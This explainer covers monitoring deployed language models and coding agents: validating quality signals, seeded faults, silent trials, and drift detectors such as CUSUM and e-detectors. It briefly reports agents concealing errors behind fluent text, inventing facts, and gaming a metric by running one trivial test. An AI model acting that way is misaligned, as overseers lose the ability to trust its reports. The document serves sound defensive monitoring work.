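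### Counting a specific symptom

Another way to avoid dilution is to choose a metric that is almost always zero when the system is working normally. Suppose one English request in 100,000 normally produces an answer with Thai characters in it, and a bug raises this to one in 1,000. Detecting the rise takes about 8,000 requests per period. If the success rate of affected answers also drops by 50 percentage points, the average success rate falls by only 0.05 points, and detecting that takes about 15 million requests.

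The count of Thai characters is much more sensitive than the failure rate because it has almost no background noise, whereas 42% of requests fail even when nothing is wrong. It also needs no labels. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. However, somebody has to know the symptom first, and a check for stray characters would not have detected the routing error.

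### Prediction-powered inference

When no specific symptom is known, the operator needs labels but may be able to afford only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines them with many cheap scores from a judge model. The correction described earlier, in which engineers checked 200 sessions and adjusted the judge's estimate from 8% to 12%, is an example. This method removes the judge's bias and can also give a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

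Let a judge score $N$ outputs, of which people label $n$. With $f$ for a judge's score, $y$ for a label and $\lambda$ for the weight on the judge, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

The first term uses all the judge's scores, and the second corrects them on the labelled outputs. If the judge is good, $y_j - \lambda f_j$ varies much less than $y_j$ does, so a few labels are enough to estimate its average. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance is approximately

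$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left[1 - \rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. If $\rho$ is zero, the scores add nothing. If $\rho$ is 0.85 and there are far more scores than labels, the variance falls by 72%. Detecting a fall from 58% to 54% would then take about 670 labels per period instead of 2,400. With a mediocre judge ($\rho = 0.5$), it would still take about 1,800.

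GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, documentation for a Python library, tests the approach in a simulation. Each simulated stream has 100 batches of 160 outputs, with human labels for 40 outputs in each batch. The true failure rate is 30%, and the monitor should raise an alarm when there is good evidence that the rate is above 35%. The judge's scores correlate with the labels at 0.85 and overstate the failure rate by five percentage points. The judge's average alone would therefore be right at the alarm threshold, even though the true rate is below it.

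According to the variance formula, combining the 40 labels in each batch with the judge's scores gives about the same precision as 87 labels alone. GLIDE compared this combined method, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, with a method that uses only the labels. Both almost never raised an alarm in 250 streams with no change, well within GLIDE's 20% limit on false alarms. A third method, which computed a fresh confidence interval for every batch, exceeded that limit before the end of the 100 batches.

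GLIDE then raised the true failure rate by between 12.5 and 22.5 points after the 25th batch. The combined method detected the rise more often and sooner than labels alone at every size tested. Both methods track the running average described earlier, whose true value doesn't pass 35% until the 17th batch after a 12.5-point rise.

A decline is easier to detect in the simulation than in a live system, for two reasons. The simulation's smallest rise is about three times the 4-point fall in MarginLab's alert. It also keeps the judge's correlation and bias the same after the change, whereas a real fault might produce mistakes that the judge can't recognise, such as confident answers with invented facts. In that case, the labels would keep the estimate correct on average, but it would become less precise just when the operator needed it to detect the fault.

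Prediction-powered inference also does little to offset dilution. With the routing error at 0.8% and a judge as good as GLIDE's, detecting the error in the average over all traffic would still take about 66,000 labels per period. Detecting it in a slice where the fault is common takes far fewer, so an operator who suspects one group of servers should label random samples from that group and from the rest, then compare them.

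## Validating a signal before it is used

The sample sizes above assume that a metric moves when quality falls. Some metrics that survive selection don't, and an operator who relies on one will take a flat line for good news. A candidate metric becomes a monitoring signal once the operator has evidence that it

1. agrees with labels (criterion validity),
2. measures what its name says (construct validity),
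3. stays quiet when nothing has changed,
4. reacts to real declines, and
5. reacts early enough to help.

Criterion and construct validity are terms from psychological testing, and a metric can have one without the other. A token count can be exact but unrelated to quality, and the "retry count" that actually counted sub-agents might have predicted bad sessions quite well.

### Agreement with labels on new sessions

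To test criterion validity, the operator draws a random sample of sessions that took place after selection ended, and engineers rate each one without seeing the metric's scores. A second engineer rates some of the same sessions. If the two engineers agree on 80% of these, a metric that matches one engineer 80% of the time does about as well as a person. Agreement between metrics and human ratings on new cases is often modest, as it was for AutoMetrics on code suggestions.

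One candidate signal is whether a coding agent changed files during a session and no test passed afterwards. In the 200 sessions labelled for selecting signals, this happened in 70% of bad sessions and 20% of good ones. The 50-point gap will probably shrink on new sessions, as usually happens when a signal is chosen for its performance on the same data. Measuring the gap on another 200 sessions with the same mix of good and bad would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16 points either way.

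The gap determines how far the signal moves in a decline. If $b$ is the share of bad sessions, the share of untested endings is

$$0.7b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.5b$$

When bad sessions rise from 20% to 30% of all sessions, untested endings rise only from 30% to 35%. If untested endings were 20 points more common in bad sessions than in good ones, the same change would raise them by 2 points, which ordinary weekly variation could hide.

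This formula holds only if the bad sessions during a decline resemble the bad sessions in the sample. If an update made the agent misread requirements but still run its tests, the share of sessions ending without tests would not change, and the signal would miss the decline. The operator can't discover this from labels collected in a normal month, so they also need to test the signal on an actual decline.

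### Checking that the name is right

To test construct validity, people read a mixture of sessions that the metric does and doesn't count, without knowing which are which, and judge whether the named event happened in each. An operator can also run the metric on an invented log with a known answer, such as ten sessions of which exactly three end untested. Comparing sessions of similar size can help show whether untested endings predict bad sessions only because both are more common on large tasks. If so, the metric is measuring task size.

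*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives several examples of names that were no longer accurate. The paper describes a monitor for the personal-assistant agent whose silent failures Wu had documented earlier. The monitor searches the text that the agent sends to its user for fluent prose that conceals an internal error. It applies five fixed rules to each text. If one fires, a language model judges the text and must support its verdict with exact quotations from it.

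Elsewhere in the same system, a quality check used a "parse rate", the number of rated items divided by the number of input items. A change of output format made this ratio meaningless, and four months later the check rejected a correctly formatted report. A weekly health check passed for three months while it tested the last fallback model as if it were the main one. The delivery software reported total failure whenever either channel was down, so an eight-hour outage on one channel produced false critical alerts although the other had delivered everything. Reading a few cases by hand would probably have exposed all three problems.

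### A/A tests

An A/A test should use the same method as the operator's real comparisons. At the 0.05 level, about 5% of A/A tests should be significant, since nothing has changed. A much higher rate often means the method treats related sessions as independent.

Assigning sessions to the two halves one by one can hide this fault, because most developers end up in both halves and the differences between developers largely cancel. Splitting by developer exposes it. Comparing one week with the next also captures shifts in mood and workload, but it requires weeks in which the vendor changed nothing, and customers of a hosted model often can't tell which weeks those are.

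A clean record also has to be long. If a signal raises no false alarm in $n$ independent quiet periods, the highest false alarm rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 53% for four periods, 22% for 12 and 5% for 59. Wu first tried the rules on four legitimate texts and they flagged none, a false positive rate of 0% that is compatible with a true rate of about half. On the first run with live output, the rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. It would have fired on that field every day, so Wu changed the rule.

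### Replaying past incidents

In an incident replay, the operator runs the finished signal, with its alarm rule fixed, on telemetry from before, during and after a known decline. The operator notes whether the alarm would have gone off and, if so, whether that would have been before people noticed the problem. Incidents that inspired the signal don't count, because it will nearly always catch them.

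Wu started from 24 written-up incidents. In 16, the text sent to the user showed nothing wrong, so no monitor that reads only this text could have caught them. Three were fully detectable from the text and five partly. Wu built six test cases from the detectable incidents, and the rules caught all six but missed four other faulty texts for which nobody had written a rule, such as one that reported an invented conference acceptance.

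The six catches show that the rules work as Wu intended. Only the four misses are evidence about new faults, and with so few cases, the true detection rate for such faults could be as high as 53%.

### Seeding faults of several sizes

When there are too few past declines to test a metric against, faults can be injected deliberately to create more. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this in software made of many small services. The researchers check that the system is healthy and that no earlier fault remains, then record its state. They inject the fault, record the state again, remove the fault, confirm that the system has recovered and take a last record. If the same procedure is used to test a metric, the last record shows whether the metric returns to normal.

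An operator also has to confirm that the fault took effect. In *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-injection tests for agents that use tools, 1,189 of 1,191 runs triggered the planned fault. The study also checked whether the fault had arrived by the time the agent first depended on the affected information, since a fault that the agent never encounters can't test anything. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) compares each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input to confirm that the telemetry differs. It also removes any marker that identifies the fault, because a monitor could otherwise score well just by finding the marker.

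A test of an alert should introduce the fault into the monitored system rather than write the expected message to the log. One critical alert in Wu's system searched for a message that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test passed anyway because the test wrote the message itself. Wu also switches off one rule at a time and checks that the incident it guards against then gets through.

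The size of a seeded fault matters as much as its type. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety constraints from an application that handles support tickets. The share of outputs that passed a policy check fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the automatic release checks reliably blocked the change. Almost any check would catch a fault that large, so the result is weak evidence that these checks would catch a 5-point drop. An operator should seed faults of several sizes, including zero, and record how often the alarm goes off at each.

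### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the signal runs on live traffic and logs its alarms, but nobody acts on them, so false alarms do little harm. Acting on the alarms would also make the signal harder to evaluate, because engineers who roll back a release after every alarm never learn whether quality would have recovered without the rollback.

Wu wrote down the conditions for ending the trial before reading its data. No recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, the monitor had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and it needed either one confirmed catch or a clean record. After the star-rating fix, the trial ran for 26 days without an alarm, and Wu switched the monitor on. This rule is lenient, since a monitor that can't detect anything would also have a clean record. Wu acknowledges that the monitor's value was unproven, but argues that waiting indefinitely for a catch would also be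 a bias.

The monitor then ran for 12 recorded days, again without an alarm. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was therefore zero divided by zero. As the protocol required, Wu reports it as undefined rather than writing "no false positives". Another 56 daily records up to October 5 also contained no alarm.

The rules sometimes raised no alert because they had missed a defect. On August 18, Wu found two such defects by reading a routine nightly summary. The agent had invented a credibility marker and had promoted a social-media source to a more trustworthy category. To count such misses, people have to label a random sample of the output from days without alerts.

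Preparing to switch the monitor on exposed two more bugs. The program never loaded the setting that was supposed to turn the monitor on, and its own test suite had been adding invented failures to the evidence file about three times a day for roughly two months. On the monitor's first day, the program built the prompt used to score quality before it added the monitor's findings, so the findings could not affect the scores, although the daily report said they did.

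### A validation plan for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent handles 2,000 sessions a week, of which 20% are bad and 30% end untested. The operator decides that the smallest change worth an alarm is a rise in bad sessions to 30%, and sets the alarm threshold 4 percentage points above the rate of untested endings in a four-week baseline period. Before collecting any new data, the operator writes down the tests and pass marks.

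| What to show | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labels | Engineers rate 200 new random sessions | Untested endings at least 40 points more common in bad sessions than in good ones |
| Measures what its name says | Engineers read 50 sessions that the metric counts and 50 that it doesn't | Metric right in at least 45 of each 50 |
| Stays quiet | 1,000 random splits by developer, plus 20 past weeks with no known change | 3% to 7% of splits significant at the 0.05 level, and at most one alarm in the 20 weeks |
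| Reacts to declines | Simulated weeks with seeded faults, plus five past incidents | Alarm in at least 70% of weeks with 30% bad sessions, and in four of the five incidents |
| Reacts early enough | The same five incidents | Alarm before people noticed in at least three |
| Works on live traffic | Eight-week silent trial, with engineers labelling 50 random sessions a week | At most one false alarm, and no four-week stretch with 30% bad sessions and no alarm |

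The 40-point threshold comes from the alarm rule. With a gap of 40 points, a 10-point rise in bad sessions raises the share of untested endings by 4 points, just enough to trigger the alarm. A metric with a true gap of 50 points would pass about 90% of the time.

For the seeded faults, the operator gives the same tasks to a healthy agent and to a copy whose file reads return only the first half of each file. Tests hidden from both agents supply the labels. The operator then mixes sessions from the two agents into simulated weeks with a chosen share of bad sessions. If the gap is 50 points and sessions are independent, the alarm should behave as follows.

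| Bad sessions | Untested endings | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 30% | Under 0.1% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 80% |
| 35% | 37.5% | Over 99% |

If the alarm rate doesn't rise with the size of the fault, that suggests the signal is reacting to something else. The file-reading fault might also barely affect whether the agent runs tests. In that case the signal fails validation, and the operator has learned of a fault it can't detect.

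Catching at least four of five past incidents is weak evidence that a signal works, because a signal that catches only half of all incidents would do this about 19% of the time. A good signal can also fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will pass all six only 53% of the time. The operator should therefore decide in advance what happens after a failure. It is legitimate to revise the signal and test it on new sessions, but adjusting it until it passes on the old ones turns validation into another round of selection.

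### The conversation-history study

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether several plausible signals could warn of a decline within a single conversation, and none did. As a conversation grows, a language model reads more of its own earlier replies, and later answers may build on any that are wrong. The user sees fluent, consistent text throughout.

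Three of Şenol's candidate signals do not require a known correct answer. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Stability is how similar the repeated replies are in wording. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of one reply.

The opening experiment used 48 mathematics problems, each given to the models in four to nine pieces. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B attempted each problem twice, once with their own earlier replies in view and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's drop from 96% to 85% was not statistically significant. Once Şenol adjusted for factors such as turn and context length, the three signals had almost no correlation with failure (between −0.05 and 0.02). Şenol could measure consistency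 on only 29 of the 48 problems, so a small association remains possible.

The main experiment used conversations of 100 turns. In each turn the user reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asks a question about the current state of a budget, an inventory, a laboratory protocol or a project plan. A program computes the exact answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and Şenol adjusted the difficulty to each one beforehand. Each model had 30 conversations, six on each of five schedules:

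- easy throughout
- hard throughout
- rising in steps at turns 34 and 68
- jumping from easy to hard at turn 51
- easy, then hard from turn 34, then easy again from turn 67

Each conversation ran in two versions. The model saw the full history in one, and only the newest message and a correct summary of the current state in the other.

With the full history, the accuracy of all three models fell from about 0.6 in turns 1 to 5 to about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions never got harder. With the summary, accuracy over the whole conversation was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The figures for GPT-4o-mini with the full history show that the signals gave little indication of the decline.

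| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The model reached a wrong state and then repeated it in increasingly similar words. Consistency eventually fell, but slowly, and it rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved.

Şenol applied five standard drift detectors to these scores and set three tests for them.

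1. Detect the early collapse. Accuracy began falling at the first turn, before a detector could learn what normal looked like. For accuracy itself, most settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. The other scores caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty.
2. Detect the scheduled changes within 33 turns in the summary version, where the collapse doesn't occur. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A detector that accumulates deviations in accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A threshold on coherence raised alarms in 11 and 16 of the 18 conversations with a change, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 without one.
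3. Give a warning before accuracy itself triggers an alarm, and do so across models. In a later check with an improved detector, coherence came first in three of the five GPT-4o-mini conversations where both scores raised an alarm, but in only one of nine for the other models.

The detectors caused part of the failure. The original monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the earliest scheduled change. Another detector never raised one because its code omitted a term from the formula. Şenol found both problems and reran the analyses, and the conclusions did not change. Testing the detectors with a seeded fault at the start would have exposed the problems sooner, and Şenol now recommends showing that a detector can fire on streams of the intended length before using it.

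The conversations were also too short for the size of the scheduled changes, which were between 10 and 30 points. If accuracy is normally 80% and the detector averages 20 turns, a single check of one conversation can detect only a drop of about 24 points or more. Pooling six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. If the detector checks at every turn from 34 to 100, the threshold for one conversation rises to 38 points. Pooling would not help with stability, which moved in the wrong direction.

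The three models in the main experiment are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study doesn't show that a current frontier model loses track of a warehouse by turn 20. Şenol tried a stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, but it stayed too accurate even at the extra difficulty levels. Testing frontier models would need harder questions. The main experiment measured stability and consistency in full only for GPT-4o-mini. The questions also had exact answers, unlike most requests to a chatbot.

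The result that agreement between a model's answers is not evidence that they are right probably carries over. Stability measures how similar the answers are, so a model that is confidently wrong will score well. How often newer models are wrong in this way is an open question, so operators need to test a stability score on the model they use. For the coding agent, that means testing the score on long sessions in which the agent fixed on the wrong module early.

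### Are past incidents a fair test?

Most operators have recorded only a handful of incidents, and critics can reasonably object that the next one will be different. Operators also fix the causes of the incidents they find, which makes those incidents less likely to recur. Wu accepts this objection. The monitor's rules were based on incidents from April to June, and the defences Wu added afterwards probably made such faults rarer by the time the monitor was running.

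One argument for replay is that old faults recur, and replay shows whether the signal would catch them. Wu's earlier audit of the same system found that its checks had prevented none of the incidents but could block 87% of them from recurring.

Different causes can have the same consequences. Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026 had unrelated causes, from misrouted requests to a word limit, but several of them made the agent's code worse. A signal that counts a broad consequence, such as failed tests, should therefore work better on new faults than one that counts a particular phrase, though it will also have more background noise.

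Seeded faults add cases, though people tend to seed faults they have already seen. It helps if someone other than the signal's designer picks the faults, and if the operator holds back entire kinds of fault for testing. A signal built on tool failures that also detects lost context has shown some ability to generalise. The rules failed a test of this sort on Wu's four unfamiliar texts.

The objection is therefore largely right about new kinds of fault. Wu still reads the agent's output every week as a user would, and this reading led to two new automatic checks in the eight weeks after the study ended.

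### How validity lapses

A signal that passes every test can stop working later. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers language models in finance, calls for repeated validation after deployment because these systems are less stable than ordinary software.

When the judging model changes, the signal needs a new baseline, as it does with AutoMetrics. If the old judge marks 9% of a fixed set of 200 labelled sessions as failures and its replacement marks 14%, the signal will jump by about 5 percentage points on the day of the switch. Scoring the fixed set with both judges beforehand shows the size of the jump, and rescoring it every week helps detect a vendor's unannounced update to a hosted judge.

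A change to the product can make a signal inaccurate. Wu's monitor recognised three codes for a failed job, but the jobs had started writing others. On a day when every job failed to parse its input, the monitor would have recorded no serious problem. Wu added a check that compares the codes the jobs write with those the monitor reads. For the coding agent, an update that runs tests in a sub-agent could make every session look as if no tests were run, so a major release calls for another reading of counted sessions.

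A signal can also become less useful when people optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a manager asks the team to reduce untested endings, and an engineer instructs the agent to run a test before finishing. The agent might comply by running one trivial test. Untested endings would fall from 30% to 5% while bad sessions stayed at 20%, and the signal would no longer separate bad sessions from good ones nearly as well. The team could only detect this by labelling new sessions. An operator who wants both a target and an alarm should use a different metric for each, and shouldn't train the agent on the alarm metric.

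### What NIST and the FDA have asked for

Neither the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set required metrics or pass marks for monitoring AI in general. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, covers three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted guidelines and good labelled data. They wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds that trigger a review when performance departs from those baselines. Some didn't know what to do after a monitor found an anomaly, and some named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle.

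The FDA has mostly asked questions. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked makers and users of AI medical devices which metrics they use, how they define them, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is not guidance or a statement of what it will expect. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper's monitoring options include repeating benchmarks against thresholds fixed in advance and having clinicians review samples of output. The paper also discusses shadow deployment, another name for a silent trial, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

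Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two questions in the FDA's paper that bear on validation. The FDA asked how a device maker can detect and respond to updates that another company makes to the underlying model. It also asked whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards. If it did, an untested monitoring signal would leave a gap in the case for the device's safety.

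The FDA has gone further on planned changes. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker describes in advance the changes it intends to make to a device's AI and how it will test them. Evidence from live use is still at an early stage. On December 3, 2026, the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of performance data from AI devices in hospitals, and it will recruit those hospitals until March 2027.

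## False alarms when many signals are watched continuously

Even a validated signal sometimes raises a false alarm by chance, and testing it more often produces more false alarms. Suppose the operator of the coding agent tests 20 independent signals, each at the 0.01 level. If nothing has changed, one round of tests has a $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the operator repeats the round every day, this will happen on about 66 days a year.

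The usual corrections for multiple comparisons cover only one round of tests. Bonferroni lowers each test's limit to 0.01/20 = 0.0005, which cuts false alarms to about 1% of days, but that is still three or four a year. The operator could also divide the limit by 365 to cover a year of daily tests. A signal would then have to be 4.7 standard deviations (the typical size of its daily variation) above normal on one day to raise an alarm. If a real decline moved the signal by one standard deviation, this test would take more than 20 years on average to detect it. The test judges each day separately, so it gives no extra weight to ten slightly bad days in a row.

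### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length (ARL) is the expected time until a detector raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. One signal tested daily at a threshold of 0.01 has an ARL of 1/0.01 = 100 days. With 20 independent signals tested this way, the daily chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.18, so the ARL falls to 1/0.18, or about 5.5 days. The detection delay is the expected time between a real decline and the alarm. A stricter threshold lengthens both the ARL and the detection delay.

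Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review what is known about this trade-off. For the best possible detectors, when the ARL $\gamma$ is large, the delay is approximately

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

where $I$ is the average amount of evidence that each observation provides after the change. If the signal follows a bell curve and shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, $I = \mu^2/2$. For a shift of one standard deviation, a tenfold increase in the ARL therefore adds log(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 days, to the delay. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it adds about 18 days.

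A longer average run length (ARL) between false alarms is often worth the slower detection. Suppose the agent has four real declines a year and the operator catches them all. With an ARL of 100 days, there are also between three and four false alarms a year, so only about half of all alarms are real. With an ARL of 1,000 days, 92% are real, but declines of one standard deviation take 4.6 days longer to detect.

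The ARL is measured in observations, so an operator who switches from daily to hourly checks without changing the threshold will get false alarms 24 times as often. The ARL is also an average, so a detector can have a long ARL and still raise many early false alarms, as Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. For example, a detector that raises an alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 otherwise has an ARL of 1,000 days.

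### The CUSUM detector

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. Let $y_t$ be the signal's distance above normal on day $t$, in standard deviations. The detector keeps a running sum

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. On a normal day $y_t - k$ is negative on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a decline it is positive on average, and the sum climbs.

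In this invented example, 30% of coding sessions normally end untested. With 2,000 sessions a week, the daily share has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The run uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and an update makes the agent worse from day 4.

| Day | Untested endings | $y_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 32.7% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30.8% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 34.6% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
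| 5 | 33.2% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 31.1% | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 35.4% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 33.8% | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 34.3% | 1.6 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of the decline, although no single day's value was more than two standard deviations above normal. The sum was last at zero on day 1, so the engineer can look for a cause that began around then.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The table shows the average number of observations until each detector raises an alarm. Both detectors watch for rises and falls.

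| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a one-standard-deviation shift four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, and operators often run both.

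A CUSUM that watches only for rises has an ARL of about 930 days, because falls cause half of the false alarms in a two-sided CUSUM. On the coding agent's daily figures, it would take about 12 days to detect a rise in bad sessions from 20% to 25%. The weekly rule in the validation plan would take about ten weeks, because it raised an alarm in only 10% of weeks when 25% of sessions were bad. But it would raise less than one false alarm in 19 years, compared with one every two and a half years for the CUSUM.

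These run lengths depend heavily on the standard deviation. If related sessions make the true daily standard deviation 1.5 times what the formula for independent sessions gives, the ARL of the one-sided CUSUM falls from about 930 days to about 70. The operator should therefore estimate the standard deviation from the signal's own quiet days and check the false alarm rate in the silent trial.

### Why every regular alarm eventually gives a false report

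Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025, revised October 2026) that no method can combine a finite ARL with a low false discovery rate if the operator is free to choose when to stop and report. For example, such an operator with 20 detectors could not have a finite ARL and also ensure that at most 10% of reported signals are false on average.

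1. Suppose that none of the signals ever changes.
2. Because the ARL is finite, the expected wait for the first alarm is finite, so an alarm comes sooner or later with probability one.
3. The operator waits for that alarm and then reports the signals that caused it.
4. Nothing has changed, so every signal in the report is false. The false discovery rate at that moment is one, and so is the family-wise error rate.

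Raising the ARL from 100 days to 10,000 delays the false report but doesn't prevent it. Methods can still limit the false discovery rate at a fixed time, such as every Monday, because on most Mondays there are no alarms. The difference matters because people usually look at a monitoring system when it raises an alarm rather than at fixed times.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a method by Gandy and Lau, which applies the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg rule at each step, on 100 unchanged data streams with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. The rate was 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7% at steps 100, 200 and 400, but 91% at the first report.

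One option is to give up the finite ARL by requiring more evidence as time passes. The detector then has a good chance of never raising a false alarm, but it detects late declines more slowly. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a version that can keep the false discovery rate across 20 signals at 10% for any stopping time. By a rough calculation, it would take up to 34 days to detect a one-standard-deviation decline that began after a year. The method they recommend, described below, would take about 20 days.

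### Error over patience

Their remedy lets the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They define error over patience as

$$\text{EOP} = \sup_{\text{changes},\;\tau} \frac{\text{FDR at time } \tau}{E[\tau]}$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the operator stops and reports, and the supremum (the worst case) covers every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected time. If a method keeps EOP at or below $\alpha$, its false discovery rate is at most $\alpha B$ for any operator whose expected monitoring time is at most $B$.

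Suppose the operator accepts an error budget of 0.1 over an expected 100 days. The level is then

$$\alpha = \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.001.$$

The false discovery rate stays at or below 10% whether the operator stops at the first alarm, at the third alarm or on day 100, as long as the expected stopping time is at most 100 days. If nothing has changed, the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm, is at least $1/\alpha$ = 1,000 days.

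The guarantee weakens as monitoring goes on. The limit is 30% at an expected 300 days and 100% at 1,000 days. When nothing has changed, the bound therefore doesn't protect an operator who waits as long as it takes for the first alarm. In practice, the operator has to divide monitoring into periods, such as 100 days, each with its own error budget.

### E-detectors and the e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule

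To control EOP, Dandapanthula and Ramdas use a type of detector that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence $M_t$ that starts at zero, is never negative and, while nothing has changed, satisfies

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$. One can think of it as a bet. Each morning, a gambler stakes a new dollar on the claim that the decline starts today and leaves all earlier winnings on the table. If nothing has changed, the game is fair at best, so after 60 days the gambler should have no more than 60 dollars on average. A pile of 20,000 dollars would be strong evidence of a change.

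This bet corresponds to an older detector, Shiryaev-Roberts, with the update rule

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the factor by which day $t$ multiplies the stakes. The factor can be anything whose expected value is at most one while nothing has changed, whatever happened on earlier days. To detect a one-standard-deviation rise in a signal that follows a bell curve, $L_t = e^{y_t - 0.5}$. Its logarithm is $y_t - 0.5$, the same quantity that the CUSUM above adds each day. In the nine-day run, $M_t$ is 12 on day 4, 117 on day 7 and about 880 on day 9.

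Raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $b$ gives an ARL of at least $b$, because $M_t$ is at least $b$ at the alarm and its expected value can't exceed the expected number of days elapsed. Ramdas shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms, since the probability of one by day $t$ is at most $t/b$. With $b$ = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%, which rules out the detector that raises an alarm on day 1 half the time. He also proves that, conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies this kind of limit for both fixed and data-dependent horizons is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

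For $K$ signals, Dandapanthula and Ramdas calculate an e-detector for each and sort the values from largest to smallest. Their e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

and reports the top $r$ signals. With 20 signals and $\alpha = 0.001$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Signals reported together | Evidence that each needs |
|---|---|
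| 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 |

The formula matches the paper's experiments, where 100 signals and a level of 0.05/400 give a threshold of 800,000 for one signal and 800,000/$r$ for $r$ signals.

Suppose the five largest values are 9,000, 7,000, 5,500, 4,800 and 4,100. None of the top four meets the threshold for its rank, but the fifth exceeds its threshold of 4,000, so the rule reports all five. If the fifth value were 3,900 and no lower-ranked signal met its threshold, the rule would report none.

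The rule's false discovery rate is at most $\alpha E[\tau]$. If the rule reports $R$ signals, each has evidence $M$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so each false report adds $1/R \le \alpha M/K$ to the share of reports that are false. That share is therefore at most $\alpha/K$ times the total evidence for the unchanged signals. At most $K$ signals are unchanged, and each has expected evidence of at most $E[\tau]$, which gives the bound.

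The signals don't have to be independent, which matters when template metrics overlap. But each factor $L_t$ must be fair given the past values of all the signals, and a signal that is a delayed copy of another breaks this condition. For example, if one chart shows today's interruptions and another shows the same figure a day late, today's value on the first chart is tomorrow's value on the second.

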